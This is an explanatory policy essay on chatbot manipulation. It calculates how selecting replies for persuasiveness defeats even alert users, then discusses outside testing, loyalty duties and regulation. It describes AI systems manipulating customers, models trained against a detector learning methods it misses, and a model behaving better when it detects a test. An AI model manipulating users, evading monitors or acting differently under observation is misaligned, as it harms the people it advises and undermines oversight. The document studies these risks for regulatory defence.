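Even a very alert listener is poor protection against a system that selects its replies for persuasiveness. Suppose a chatbot drafts 100 replies to a customer, 10 of them manipulative. The customer would flag each manipulative reply with a probability of 80% and each honest one with a probability of 5%, independently of the rest. She would be far better at spotting manipulation than people were in the experiment with sponsored books.

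On average she would flag 8 manipulative replies and 4.5 honest ones, so more than a third of her flags would be wrong. That leaves 2 manipulative replies and 85.5 honest ones unflagged. If the system sends one of these at random, the chance that it is manipulative is about 2.3%.

Now suppose that the manipulative replies persuade best, and that the system sends the most persuasive reply she wouldn't flag. It will send a manipulative one unless she would flag all ten. The probability that she would flag all ten is 0.8^10, or about 0.107, so the system sends her a manipulative reply about 89% of the time.

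| Chance that she flags a given manipulative reply | Manipulative reply sent, if the system picks at random | Manipulative reply sent, if it picks the most persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3% | 89% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 40% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 10% |

Drafting more replies increases the risk of manipulation. If 100 of 1,000 drafts are manipulative, even a listener with a 99% chance of catching each one would receive a manipulative reply 63% of the time.

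The 89% figure assumes that she judges each reply independently and that manipulative replies are the most persuasive. If all ten manipulative replies used the same trick, she might catch all of them or none, and the figure would fall to 20%. The second assumption is doubtful for present systems. In the DeepMind experiment, telling Gemini to manipulate people added little to its success, except on health. If only three of the manipulative replies were more persuasive than every honest one, and the other seven were less persuasive than every honest one, the figure would be 49%.

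A company can get the same result without drafting a hundred replies for each customer. The studio that tried forty versions of its fox was selecting among them, and a developer that trains a model on sales does the same over millions of conversations. If the studio drops any version that players complain about, it will tend to end up with a fox that sells castles and draws no complaints. Training a model against a detector like DISARM carries the same risk, because the model may learn methods the detector misses.

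Improving the listener's ability to spot manipulation from 80% to 95% cuts the figure from 89% to 40%. Ending the selection for persuasiveness cuts it to 2.3%, even if her ability stays at 80%. Regulators would therefore gain more from controlling what companies optimize for than from training customers to spot manipulation. OpenAI has said that it intends to optimize its models' responses for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. But a shop that rents the model could still generate several replies and send the one that sells best.

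### Measuring what a system does to people

Outsiders can rarely see what a company optimizes, but they can measure the results. A tester could assign people at random to a chatbot or to a plain page of information, then compare what the two groups believe or buy. Nobody has to identify the method, so the test could detect the effects of a technique that the chatbot's own developer doesn't know about.

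Good evidence also changes minds, so a large effect doesn't prove manipulation. The tester could randomly choose which of two pension funds the chatbot promotes, one cheap and one needlessly expensive. Honest arguments should persuade more people to choose the cheap fund. If the chatbot persuades 30% of people to choose the cheap fund and 29% to choose the expensive one, its success has very little to do with the funds' merits. For a chatbot that already recommends products, the tester could change which fund pays the commission and see whether its recommendations shift toward that fund.

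Small effects take large samples to detect. A tester would need about 6,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, that a chatbot had raised a product's share of purchases from 20% to 22%. Among a million shoppers, that change would mean 20,000 extra purchases. The shop could easily measure it with its own customers, so a law on outside testing should give testers access to the experiments that companies already run.

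Tests that last an afternoon will miss influence that builds up over a year, and averages can hide harm to a few unusually susceptible people. Testers also can't ethically run high-stakes tests, such as letting a chatbot try to talk people out of their savings. A model might also behave better when it detects a test. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks anyone is testing it, but a tester can't assume that it will.

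*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. The tests use a small number of scenarios to cover as many of its statements as possible. They are useful for finding replies that break a rule, but measuring persuasion also requires studying how people respond, because a reply can comply with every written rule and still change someone's mind for bad reasons.

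| Rule | Sound advice the father can't check | A secret commission | A technique nobody has identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on methods | Allowed | Slanted advice forbidden, if someone can show the slant | Forbidden by a list of permitted methods, but hard to enforce |
| Disclosure test | Allowed | Red flag | Missed if the system can't explain what it is doing |
| Tools for listeners | At risk from false alarms | Caught if the tool has access to the aim | Missed |
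| Duties based on trust | Allowed | Forbidden | Company has to explain a suspicious result |
| Outside testing | Allowed if people end up better informed | Caught if the effect is large enough | Caught if the effect is large enough |

When nobody can recognize a persuader's methods, the most promising approach is to impose a duty of loyalty on companies whose chatbots advise people and have outsiders test whether they comply. A campaign's chatbot openly serves the campaign, so a duty of loyalty to the voter would make no sense, and regulators would have to rely on the tests and on limits to its methods. The tests should be in proportion to the risk. A florist's chatbot doesn't need a trial with 13,000 people, but a company that advises millions about their health or savings can afford one.
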